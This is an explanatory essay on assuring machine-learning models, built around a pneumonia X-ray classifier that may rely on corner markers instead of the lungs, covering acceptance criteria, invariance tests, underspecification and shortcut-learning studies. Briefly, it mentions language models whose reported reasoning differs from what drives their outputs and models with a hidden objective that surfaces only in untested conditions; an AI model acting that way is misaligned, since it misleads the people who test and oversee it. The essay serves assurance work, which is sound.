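# Should the assurance of AI models require evidence that they are right for the right reasons?

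## What assurance is and where a model's reasons enter it

Assurance means giving others justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railway signalling and nuclear plants, and developers and buyers of artificial intelligence now do it for models that learn their behaviour from data. The main evidence for these models is usually accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer on data whose answers people already know. People disagree about whether accuracy is enough or whether those who accept a model should also ask how it reaches its answers.

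Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to buy an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. This one marks chest X-rays that show pneumonia so that radiologists can read those first. The seller tested it on 2,000 X-rays, and it was right on 1,940 of them (97%). What else should the clinic want to know?

Part of the answer lies in ordinary details of the test. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients had pneumonia. The 60 errors could all be false alarms on healthy lungs, or they could all be missed pneumonias, in which case the classifier would miss 30% of the patients it is meant to find and still be 97% accurate. The clinic should ask how many errors were of each kind and whose X-rays were used.

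Technicians often place a small marker in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose the hospitals that supplied the images used one style of marker on the wards, where patients are sicker, and another for outpatients. A classifier could then score well by responding to the marker and hardly at all to the lungs. The 97% result doesn't rule this out, because the test images carry the same markers as the training images. Researchers would call relying on the marker a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training and test data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

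### Training, testing and the acceptance criterion

A developer builds a classifier like this one by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. The developer collects pairs of an input x (an X-ray) and a label y (pneumonia or not), and assumes that some unknown function f links them, so that y = f(x). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the gap between its answers and the labels. The result is a function h that approximates f. Nobody writes down what pneumonia looks like, so the labelled images take the place of a specification. Training is also partly random, so repeated runs give different models, and several of them may pass the same tests.

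A model can fit its training data and fail on other data, so developers hold some data back. Paterson and colleagues ask for three separate datasets. Developers build the model with development data and choose among candidates with internal test data. They do not use the verification data, which is reserved for testing the model once they consider it fit for release.

Held-back data often come from the same source as the training data. A test on such data is in-distribution, meaning that its inputs resemble the ones the model learned from. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution. For the clinic, these might be X-rays from a new machine, X-rays of children, or X-rays from a technician who uses other markers. In *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Fornell quotes the College's representative Wald as saying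 that AI may not work in a practice the way it did in testing before sale. A draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* therefore recommends "local acceptance testing", in which a practice's own experts try the model on the practice's data, against measures they agreed on beforehand.

Those measures serve as acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion is a condition that someone must show a model to meet before anyone may use it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let A stand for the assumptions about the setting (adult patients, say, and the clinic's own machines), let G stand for what the output has to satisfy, and let AC be the lowest success rate anyone will tolerate. The model is acceptable if

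P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

where the probability weights every possible input by how often it will turn up in use. The trouble is the weighting. For any complex setting, Burton notes, nobody fully knows how often each input will occur, so nobody can calculate the left-hand side. What people calculate is a stand-in, the number of failures in a test divided by the number of inputs tested. For the clinic that is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%. The statistical margin on this figure is under one percentage point either way, which sounds reassuring. But the margin covers only the luck of the draw from the seller's source of X-rays. It has no bearing on whether the clinic's X-rays are like the seller's.

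### The clinic's assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. NHS standards already require a safety case for health software, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding explanations of a model's outputs to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the parts of an assurance case. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument connects them in steps, each supporting a claim with smaller claims or directly with evidence, up to a single top claim.

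The clinic's case might look like this:

1. The classifier is acceptable for deciding which adult chest X-rays the clinic's radiologists read first. (This is the top claim, and it rests on the other three.)
2. On the test images, the classifier misses no more than 5 in 100 pneumonias. (Evidence: the test results.)
3. The test images are a good enough stand-in for the X-rays the clinic will take. (Evidence: a comparison of patients, machines and disease rates.)
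4. If claim 2 or claim 3 stops being true, staff will notice in time. (Evidence: a monitoring plan.)

The top claim is deliberately narrow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise limits the top claim for any AI system to the system's defined scope, but requires the claim to hold throughout the system's life.

Getting from "accurate on the test set" to "acceptable in use" depends on claim 3. The template by Paterson and colleagues has one box for the claim that the model meets its requirement on the test data, and another for the claim that those data are sufficient for the setting in which the model will operate. A high score supports only the first of these. Burton acknowledges that some inference always remains after all the evidence is in. He calls it a "leap of faith" and sees the task of assurance as making it as small as possible.

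To support claim 3, the clinic can compare the two sets of X-rays on everything it can measure, but no two sets match in every respect. The model's reasons matter because they determine which mismatches are important. A new style of marker is harmless if the classifier responds to the lungs, but it could ruin the classifier's performance if the classifier responds to the marker, even when the patients and machines stay the same. If somebody can establish a mechanism-level claim, meaning a claim about which features or internal steps produce a model's output, the clinic could use it in the assurance case to identify which differences to worry about.

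Safety engineers are already familiar with wrong reasons as a cause of error. In Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector for automated driving, the table of possible errors includes false positives that arise from spurious correlations in the training data. Requiring the developer to prove that the model does not rely on wrong reasons would go further.

### Three kinds of evidence

Sample testing measures how often a model is right on data drawn to resemble its intended use. The seller's 97% is at least meant to be such a measurement.

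Constructed-input testing measures a model's outputs on inputs built so that different possible reasons would give different answers. The clinic could take a hundred X-rays and digitally swap the ward markers for outpatient markers, leaving the lungs untouched. A classifier that depends on the lungs will give the same answers as before, while one that depends on the marker will change many of them. The clinic can do this without examining the model's internals, as long as the seller lets it run the model. Outputs alone can therefore support a claim about a model's reasons, which greatly affects how much of a burden it would be to require such claims.

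Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test of this type for systems that decide on matters such as loans or job applications. The test repeats the calculation with the applicant's race or gender changed and compares the decisions. They suggest it partly because the obvious remedy, deleting race from the data, can fail when the model uses a proxy such as the postal code. They also call the reasons that such methods supply "admittedly weak", and one might agree, because the marker swap detects only dependence on the marker. If the classifier depends on the exposure setting of the X-ray machine, which nobody thought to vary, the swap will not detect this.

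Artificial inputs don't always provide evidence about a model's reasons, either. Paterson and colleagues describe a test that adds more and more simulated fog to road images until a stop-sign detector falls below its required performance. The test measures how much fog the detector can take, but not whether it responds to the shape of the sign, its colour or the post it stands on. To find out, a tester would have to build images that separate these features, such as one of a red octagon with no post.

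Internal evidence comes from a model's weights or activations rather than its outputs. Weights are the parameters that training sets, and activations are the values the model computes from them for a particular input. An analyst might train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given property from the activations, to find out whether the X-ray model represents the marker. Or the analyst might use ablation, disabling the part that seems to represent the marker and seeing how the output changes. In principle, such analysis could reveal a dependence that no tester had thought of. Burton includes these "introspective measures" among the possible evidence but warns that they may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors, and sees them as useful mainly for strengthening other analyses.

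### The dependability perspective

The strongest precedent for demanding reasons comes from critical systems engineering and predates machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby call it the dependability perspective. Its premise is that where failure would be catastrophic, testing must be supported by "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or limits them.

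The argument for this is arithmetical. A modern airliner is allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Suppose engineers run a system for n hours, see no failure, and know nothing else about it. They can then claim only about an even chance of another n hours without failure. To support a figure of one failure in a billion hours, they would have to test for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take more than a century.

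In this tradition, engineers still need testing, but knowing how a system works lets them predict a much longer period without failure from the same number of test hours. Suppose they have examined the design and construction closely enough to be 95% confident that the system contains no faults. By a method known as conservative Bayesian inference, n hours without failure then support a prediction of about 10n further hours without one. The engineers can also proceed in stages. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence over some 100,000 hours may be enough at first, and 10,000 hours of testing will supply it. Each year of service then provides the evidence for predicting the next.

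Learned models do not fit the scheme, because training sets millions or billions of weights by trial and adjustment, and there is usually no specification to check the result against. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the hope that a model that is right on its training examples will also be right on similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this. In the June 2025 revision of their report, they note that researchers have made progress in linking concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judge that this is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

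Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, consider that understanding of learned models out of reach for now. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the model and put the safety into the system around it, rather than require developers to supply the understanding before anyone uses the model. For example, an AI pilot can fly an unmanned aircraft if a conventional navigation system, which engineers do understand, overrides the pilot whenever the aircraft strays from its permitted airspace. They describe the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and favour the latter.

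The clinic's guard is the radiologist, who reads every X-ray anyway, so a pneumonia that the classifier misses is diagnosed late rather than not at all. This protection is weaker if the radiologist comes to rely on the classifier's ordering, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A simple conventional program could not check the classifier's work, because conventional programs are bad at recognising pneumonia in images.

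They are also less strict about uses like this one than their starting point suggests. For systems with a specific function and modest risks, including support for reading medical images, they allow that statistically valid testing might be adequate without an account of how the model works. But testers must draw the cases at random from actual use, have a correct way of judging each answer, and give grounds for thinking that the future will resemble the past. They say the usual benchmark tests of AI systems do not qualify. The seller's 2,000 X-rays would not qualify either, because they came from other hospitals.

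### The question

Suppose the clinic adds a fifth line to its case, stating that the classifier's answers depend on the appearance of the lungs and not on markers or other traces of how the image was made. Few people would object to including this line. The dispute is over requiring it, which would mean rejecting a model without it even if the model's test results were good. The question is whether a mechanism-level claim like this one should be a condition of acceptance, and if so, for which uses and on what evidence.

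The uses matter because the clinic might reasonably do without the fifth line if the classifier only sorts a queue, but insist on it if the classifier will send patients home before any doctor has looked at the image. The kind of evidence the clinic accepts for the claim matters just as much. The seller can do marker swaps in an afternoon, but internal evidence requires access to the weights and an analysis that the seller may not know how to do.

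## What "the right reasons" can mean

In the clinic's fifth line, the lungs are the right thing for a classifier to respond to and the marker is the wrong thing. Almost everyone would agree, though not always for the same reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a real pneumonia model that had learned to detect such a marker, a metal token, and ask what was wrong with it. The token is irrelevant to the disease. Its position differs between hospitals, so the model may fail in a new one. No doctor would diagnose pneumonia that way, and patients could come to harm. All these complaints apply to the token, but in other cases only one or two do, and then it matters which one an acceptance criterion is based on.

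Researchers have not settled on one definition of a spurious correlation. Of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang classified, 44% objected to correlations that fail on new data, 36% to irrelevant ones, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones that a person would not use. Some papers raised more than one objection. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

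Someone who asks for "the right reasons" could mean any of five things:

1. The model uses the features that a human expert would use (the expert sense).
2. It uses features that have a causal tie to the answer (the causal sense).
3. Its output does not change when irrelevant features change (the invariance sense).
4. Its internal steps carry out the intended procedure (the procedural sense).
5. Its reasons are ones that law or ethics permits (the permissibility sense).

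In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built the expert sense into training. An expert marks the parts of an input that the model should not use, and the model is penalised during training according to how much its output would change if those parts changed slightly. The resulting models did much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. However, the expert sense ties a model to what experts already know, and some buyers want a model because it might pick up things that experts miss.

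The causal sense has to count effects of the answer as well as its causes, because pneumonia causes the shadow on the lung, not the reverse. Even then, it can be too strict. Bell and Wang point out that the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight, although neither causes the other. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious. If "spurious" instead means that a feature goes with the correct answer in the data but has no stable connection to it, moonlight is acceptable and the X-ray marker is not.

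The procedural sense is about what happens between input and output. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *a geometric calculator* (2026), describes a language model that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2 (0), by 5 (4), by 10 (4) and so on, then combines the results. This method is sound arithmetic, though schools don't teach it. A criterion that required the schoolbook procedure would reject a good calculator, so "intended" should mean any procedure that is valid for the task.

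A feature can be stable and predictive and still not be a right reason in the permissibility sense. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict abuse, but a model that relies on such mentions will also flag innocent posts by or about the groups.

### Invariance as a formula

Split the input into a relevant part c (the lungs) and an irrelevant part s (the marker), and write f for the model itself. The invariance sense then requires, for every c, that

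f(c, s) = f(c, s′) for every s and s′

This condition concerns only behaviour, so the clinic can test it with the marker swap, without evidence from inside the model. A single changed answer refutes the condition, but even a thousand unchanged answers support it without proving it, because "every s" covers more markers than anyone will try.

Real inputs rarely split so neatly, so *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a more careful version. Z is the thing that shouldn't matter, and X(z) is the input that would have occurred if Z had had the value z and nothing else had been different. The condition becomes f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). If Z is the exposure setting of the X-ray machine, for example, changing it alters how the lungs themselves look, so there is no separate patch of the image to swap. The model passes only if it relies on features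 of the image that the setting doesn't affect.

Ordinary test data can't confirm this, because each patient was X-rayed in only one setting. Veitch and colleagues derive a weaker condition that ordinary data can test. Where the answer causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows, an invariant model's outputs should have the same distribution for each value of Z among patients with the same diagnosis. The clinic could therefore compare the classifier's outputs for pneumonia patients with ward markers and those with outpatient markers, and do the same for healthy patients. A gap would suggest a problem with either the classifier or the causal assumptions. For example, pneumonia on the wards may be more advanced and easier to see. Finding no gap would not prove invariance, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

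### A variable that enters the sum and never matters

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a toy model that separates the invariance sense from the procedural one. The task is to report whether x is 0 or 1. The model also receives y, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the task. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and otherwise 0. There are only four possible inputs:

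| x | y | z = x + 0.3xy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The output always equals x, whatever the value of y, so the model satisfies the invariance formula with c = x and s = y. But the computation does use y, which moves z from 1 to 1.3 when x is 1. An analyst who inspected the model would correctly report that it uses an irrelevant variable. If the intended procedure was to read x and ignore y, the model fails in the procedural sense.

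Vandenburgh, who asks when users can know that an output is correct, sees nothing wrong with this model's predictions and treats such findings from inspection as evidence that further facts can override. That seems right for this model, but small changes would make y matter. If y could also be −2, then x = 1 would give z = 0.4 and a wrong answer. So the invariance holds over a particular range of s, which a criterion should state. The criterion should also state what counts as the output. If the clinic sorted its queue by the classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no answer, a marker that shifted every score slightly without flipping any answer would still change whose case is read first.

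### Predictive features that experts do not use

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make a model get it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations often act on real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks, adjusted to average zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label times the feature has a positive average over the data. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst small change to every image. A useful feature that does not meet this second condition is called non-robust.

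To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each photograph, altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong class, and the model trained on those images still classified 43.7% correctly.

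A model that relies on these patterns fails in the expert sense. Whether it fails in the invariance sense depends on whether the patterns belong in c or in s, which the formula does not specify. Ilyas and colleagues note that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations of these models to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

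Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help under any method of training. They tried four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. The lowest figure for non-robust features was 31%, and Li and colleagues regard these features as more like shortcuts. However, their test measures how many kinds of training can use a feature, not whether the feature will keep predicting the disease, which is what a clinic needs to know.

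*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use these features if they could recognise them. They might, since doctors already rely on blood tests for substances that nobody can see. But a blood test usually comes with some explanation of why the substance goes with the disease, and so of when it might stop doing so. The CIFAR-10 result comes with no such explanation, and its test photographs came from the same source as the originals.

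### Equal behaviour, different structure

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that testing outputs could not establish that a model is right for the right reasons in the procedural sense, even with unlimited data. Two models could both give the correct answer on every possible input, one by steps that mirror how the phenomenon works and the other by different steps. Because their accuracy would be identical, it couldn't be used to distinguish them. Accurate explanations of the two models would describe different steps, but someone would still need independent knowledge of the phenomenon to know which description matched it.

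*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but differ internally. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on all its inputs. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained the other by the conventional method to draw the same picture. In the conventionally trained network, information about a single concept was split into disconnected pieces, and things that should have been independent affected one another. The evolved network was largely free of both problems.

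Anyone accepting a model has two reasons to care how it reaches its answers, even though two models that agree on every input would never give a patient different answers. First, people can check every input of a skull network but not every possible X-ray, so they can't confirm that two X-ray models always agree. Second, developers go on changing models after release. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, the evolved network was far better at varying a whole concept at once. They hypothesise that large models have the disorganised kind of structure and generalise and learn less well because of it.

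### Plausible, faithful and robust

People often offer an explanation of a model as evidence that its reasons are right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

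Asking users doesn't reveal whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights wouldn't reflect the model's reasons. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation.

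The same gap exists for language models that write out their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that found a difference between the reasoning a model reports and the factors that drive its output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback could work against faithful explanations. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), measuring faithfulness is an unsolved problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one common assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but leave its merits open. The two skull networks are a counterexample to it. Comparing explanation methods is not a reliable solution either, because several methods can agree and all be wrong,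 as Schuster and Boge point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025).

An explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the model's reasons are bad. If the classifier responds to the marker, a faithful explanation would reveal that bad reason, and the clinic would want to know about it.

Robustness is a separate property again, because a model can respond to the lungs and still fail when an attacker alters the image of the lungs. Vandenburgh compares this with human perception, which a trickster can fool by painting mules to look like zebras, and holds that what matters is how likely such an attack is where the model is used. Some attacks exploit no feature of the data, only blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". A classifier that relied on the wrong feature could also do well in a test of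 adversarial robustness. A corner marker, for example, is large and plain to see, so invisible changes to pixels won't remove it, and it could well count as a robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

### Who decides what is relevant

Someone has to draw the line between c and s before testing for invariance, and Veitch and colleagues leave this to the analyst. For instance, whether a model may use a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it depends on what the prediction is for. Using context can also be legitimate. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, observes that people use context too, and treats it as harmful only when it is enough to trigger an answer with the object absent. The dispute over whether image classifiers should rely on shape or texture is partly about where to draw this line.

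Data can't always distinguish the right reasons from the wrong ones. Oh and Jin consider patients' positioning. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can sample. A model that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease will give the same answers on all the available images, and more images of the same kind won't show which is which. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one could distinguish the models, and so could images from a ward that positions everyone identically. But to look for such a case, someone must already suspect that posture is not part of the disease.

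Experts can misclassify features in two ways. If they put a real sign of disease in s, the test penalises a model for using good information. If they put a worthless feature in c, a model that relies on it passes. The second mistake is worse for a clinic because it creates false confidence, whereas the first produces a visible failure that people can argue about. If two of the clinic's radiologists disagree about whether the outline of the heart is relevant, the clinic can vary the outline and see whether the classifier's answers change. If they don't, the disagreement doesn't affect this classifier. If they do, the clinic needs evidence that the outline predicts pneumonia among its own patients, and the assurance case should record the dispute. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define such tests, which would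 at least stop the seller from deciding alone which features are relevant.

### Which sense for which decision

For the clinic's queue, the invariance sense is enough. The model is fixed, the task is narrow, and staff can list most of the ways their X-rays differ from the seller's. They need to know that those differences don't change the model's answers, and swaps can provide good evidence of that.

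A health service that wants to use the same classifier in hundreds of hospitals can't list in advance how the hospitals differ. It has more reason to ask for the causal sense, because a feature that pneumonia itself produces is more likely to stay linked to the disease in a hospital nobody has studied.

If the radiologist is supposed to check each answer against the area the classifier highlights, the expert sense matters because the radiologist can check only signs he or she recognises. The check is also worthless unless the highlighting faithfully shows what the classifier relied on.

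Decisions about loans, jobs or bail require the permissibility sense, even if they require other senses too, because high accuracy doesn't make a forbidden reason acceptable. Much of the testing can still use the invariance formula, because Veitch and colleagues show that when Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, their condition is equivalent to a standard definition of fairness. What to include in Z is a legal or ethical question.

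The procedural sense takes the most work to establish, and most buyers don't need it. The case for asking for it is strongest when testers can't reproduce the circumstances in which a catastrophic error would occur, or when the claim is that a model lacks a property, such as a hidden objective, that might show in its behaviour only in circumstances testers can't reproduce.

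## How a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons

Suppose the seller has two pneumonia classifiers and tests both on the same 1,000 X-rays. Classifier M responds only to the marker in the corner. The marker's style matches the diagnosis (ward style with pneumonia, outpatient style without) on 980 of the images, so M is right 98% of the time. Classifier L responds to the lungs and is right 95% of the time in any hospital. Based on these scores, the seller would offer M to the clinic. But the clinic's technicians use the two styles less consistently, so the marker matches the diagnosis on only 60% of X-rays there. At the clinic, M is right 60% of the time and L is still right 95% of the time.

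It helps to sort the test images by whether the marker matched:

| Correct answers | Marker matches (980 images) | Marker doesn't match (20 images) | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (marker only) | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| L (lungs) | 931 | 19 | 950 |

Only the 20 mismatched images could have shown that M relies on the marker. M gets all 20 wrong, but in the overall score these errors look like an ordinary 2% error rate, and M does better than L on the other 980 images. M scores higher than L overall whenever the marker matches on more than 95% of the test images.

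The test results still contain evidence against M, because it errs on exactly the images with mismatched markers. Anyone who had recorded the marker styles would see this immediately, but usually nobody has. If the marker had matched on all 1,000 images, M would have scored 100%, and no breakdown of the results could have shown that it relied on the marker.

### What a clean test record proves

If a model fails on each test input with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 inputs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would need about three million inputs without a failure.

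The bound holds only under certain conditions, which *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, sets out for test results in general. Like the margin on the seller's 97%, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. It also requires that nobody used the test data to choose the model. A seller who tests several classifiers and offers the one with the best score violates this condition, and that score will tend to overstate the classifier's accuracy.

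By the same arithmetic, testing rare cases by sampling takes many X-rays. To be 95% confident that a classifier fails on fewer than 1% of X-rays with mismatched markers, the clinic needs to test about 300 of them without a failure. If only 2% of X-rays have mismatched markers, it has to collect about 15,000 to find that many. It needs far fewer if it swaps the markers itself. If 300 swaps produce no changed answers, the clinic can be 95% confident that such swaps change the answer less than about 1% of the time. This result applies only to the kinds of marker the clinic tried, on X-rays like the ones it used.

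### Equal scores, different models

Relying on the marker raises M's test score, so training for accuracy pushes a model to rely on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks are good evidence in the training data because they record a doctor's judgment, but they may be missing when a model is used to help form that judgment.

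D'Amour and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different situation, in which a sound model could score just as well as an unsound one and the test gives no reason to prefer it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. The marker example needs only small changes to show this:

| Classifier | Accuracy when marker matches | Accuracy when it doesn't | Test (98% match) | Clinic (60% match) |
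|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 100% | 0% | 98% | 60% |
| Marker and lungs | 99% | 50% | 98% | 79% |
| Lungs only, improved | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

All three classifiers score 98% on the test, and a fourth could score 98% in yet another way.

One of the simplest cases in the paper comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections depend on a transmission rate β and on D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 per day with β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.6 and D = 2. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 1.5% in the second. The early weeks don't contain enough information to choose between them, even though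 nothing is wrong with the data or the form of the model.

To find out whether this happens with large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The scores on ordinary photographs were almost useless for predicting which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

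D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hundred copies of a language model that scored how similar two sentences were did about equally well at the task, but differed widely in how they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a copy's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions. Its copies varied more than chance would easily explain on only one of four skin types, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

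In an assurance case, evidence about a model's reasons therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If the seller retrains the classifier on the same data with the same code and it scores 98% again, the clinic should still repeat its marker swaps.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Something close to the marker example has happened with real X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing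 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because many of the pairs to be ranked consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital is easy for a network, and one trained to do it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. On the Indiana images, where recognising the hospital didn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.815.

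Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the trained network did better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained with equal rates, but it did no better on images from Indiana.

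Networks did significantly worse on outside images in three of five comparisons. The other two are weak evidence that performance held up, because both involved Indiana, where only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to measure performance precisely. The network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH images, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a sizeable drop remains possible.

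The first models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays had an even worse problem. Developers took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so every difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Their positives were 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to offer fewer shortcuts. Its positives and negatives still came from separate collections, but both were from the region around Valencia in Spain.

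The models had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from whichever dataset they were trained on. On images from the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset was used for training, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models to account for randomness in training.

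A drop in performance doesn't prove that a model relied on a wrong reason, because a sound reason can also stop working. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of Covid-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a Covid classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. We can't tell from these two figures alone whether a shortcut was responsible. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations in their own study. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models tested with only those positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of Covid, which makes it unlikely that "positive" was simply defined differently in their two datasets.

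They then looked for the cues. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. But they frequently highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, as well as the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted odds of Covid rose by a factor of about a million, enough to turn a confident "no" into an even chance. The positive image's odds fell by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because positive patients in the training data tended to be positioned that way.

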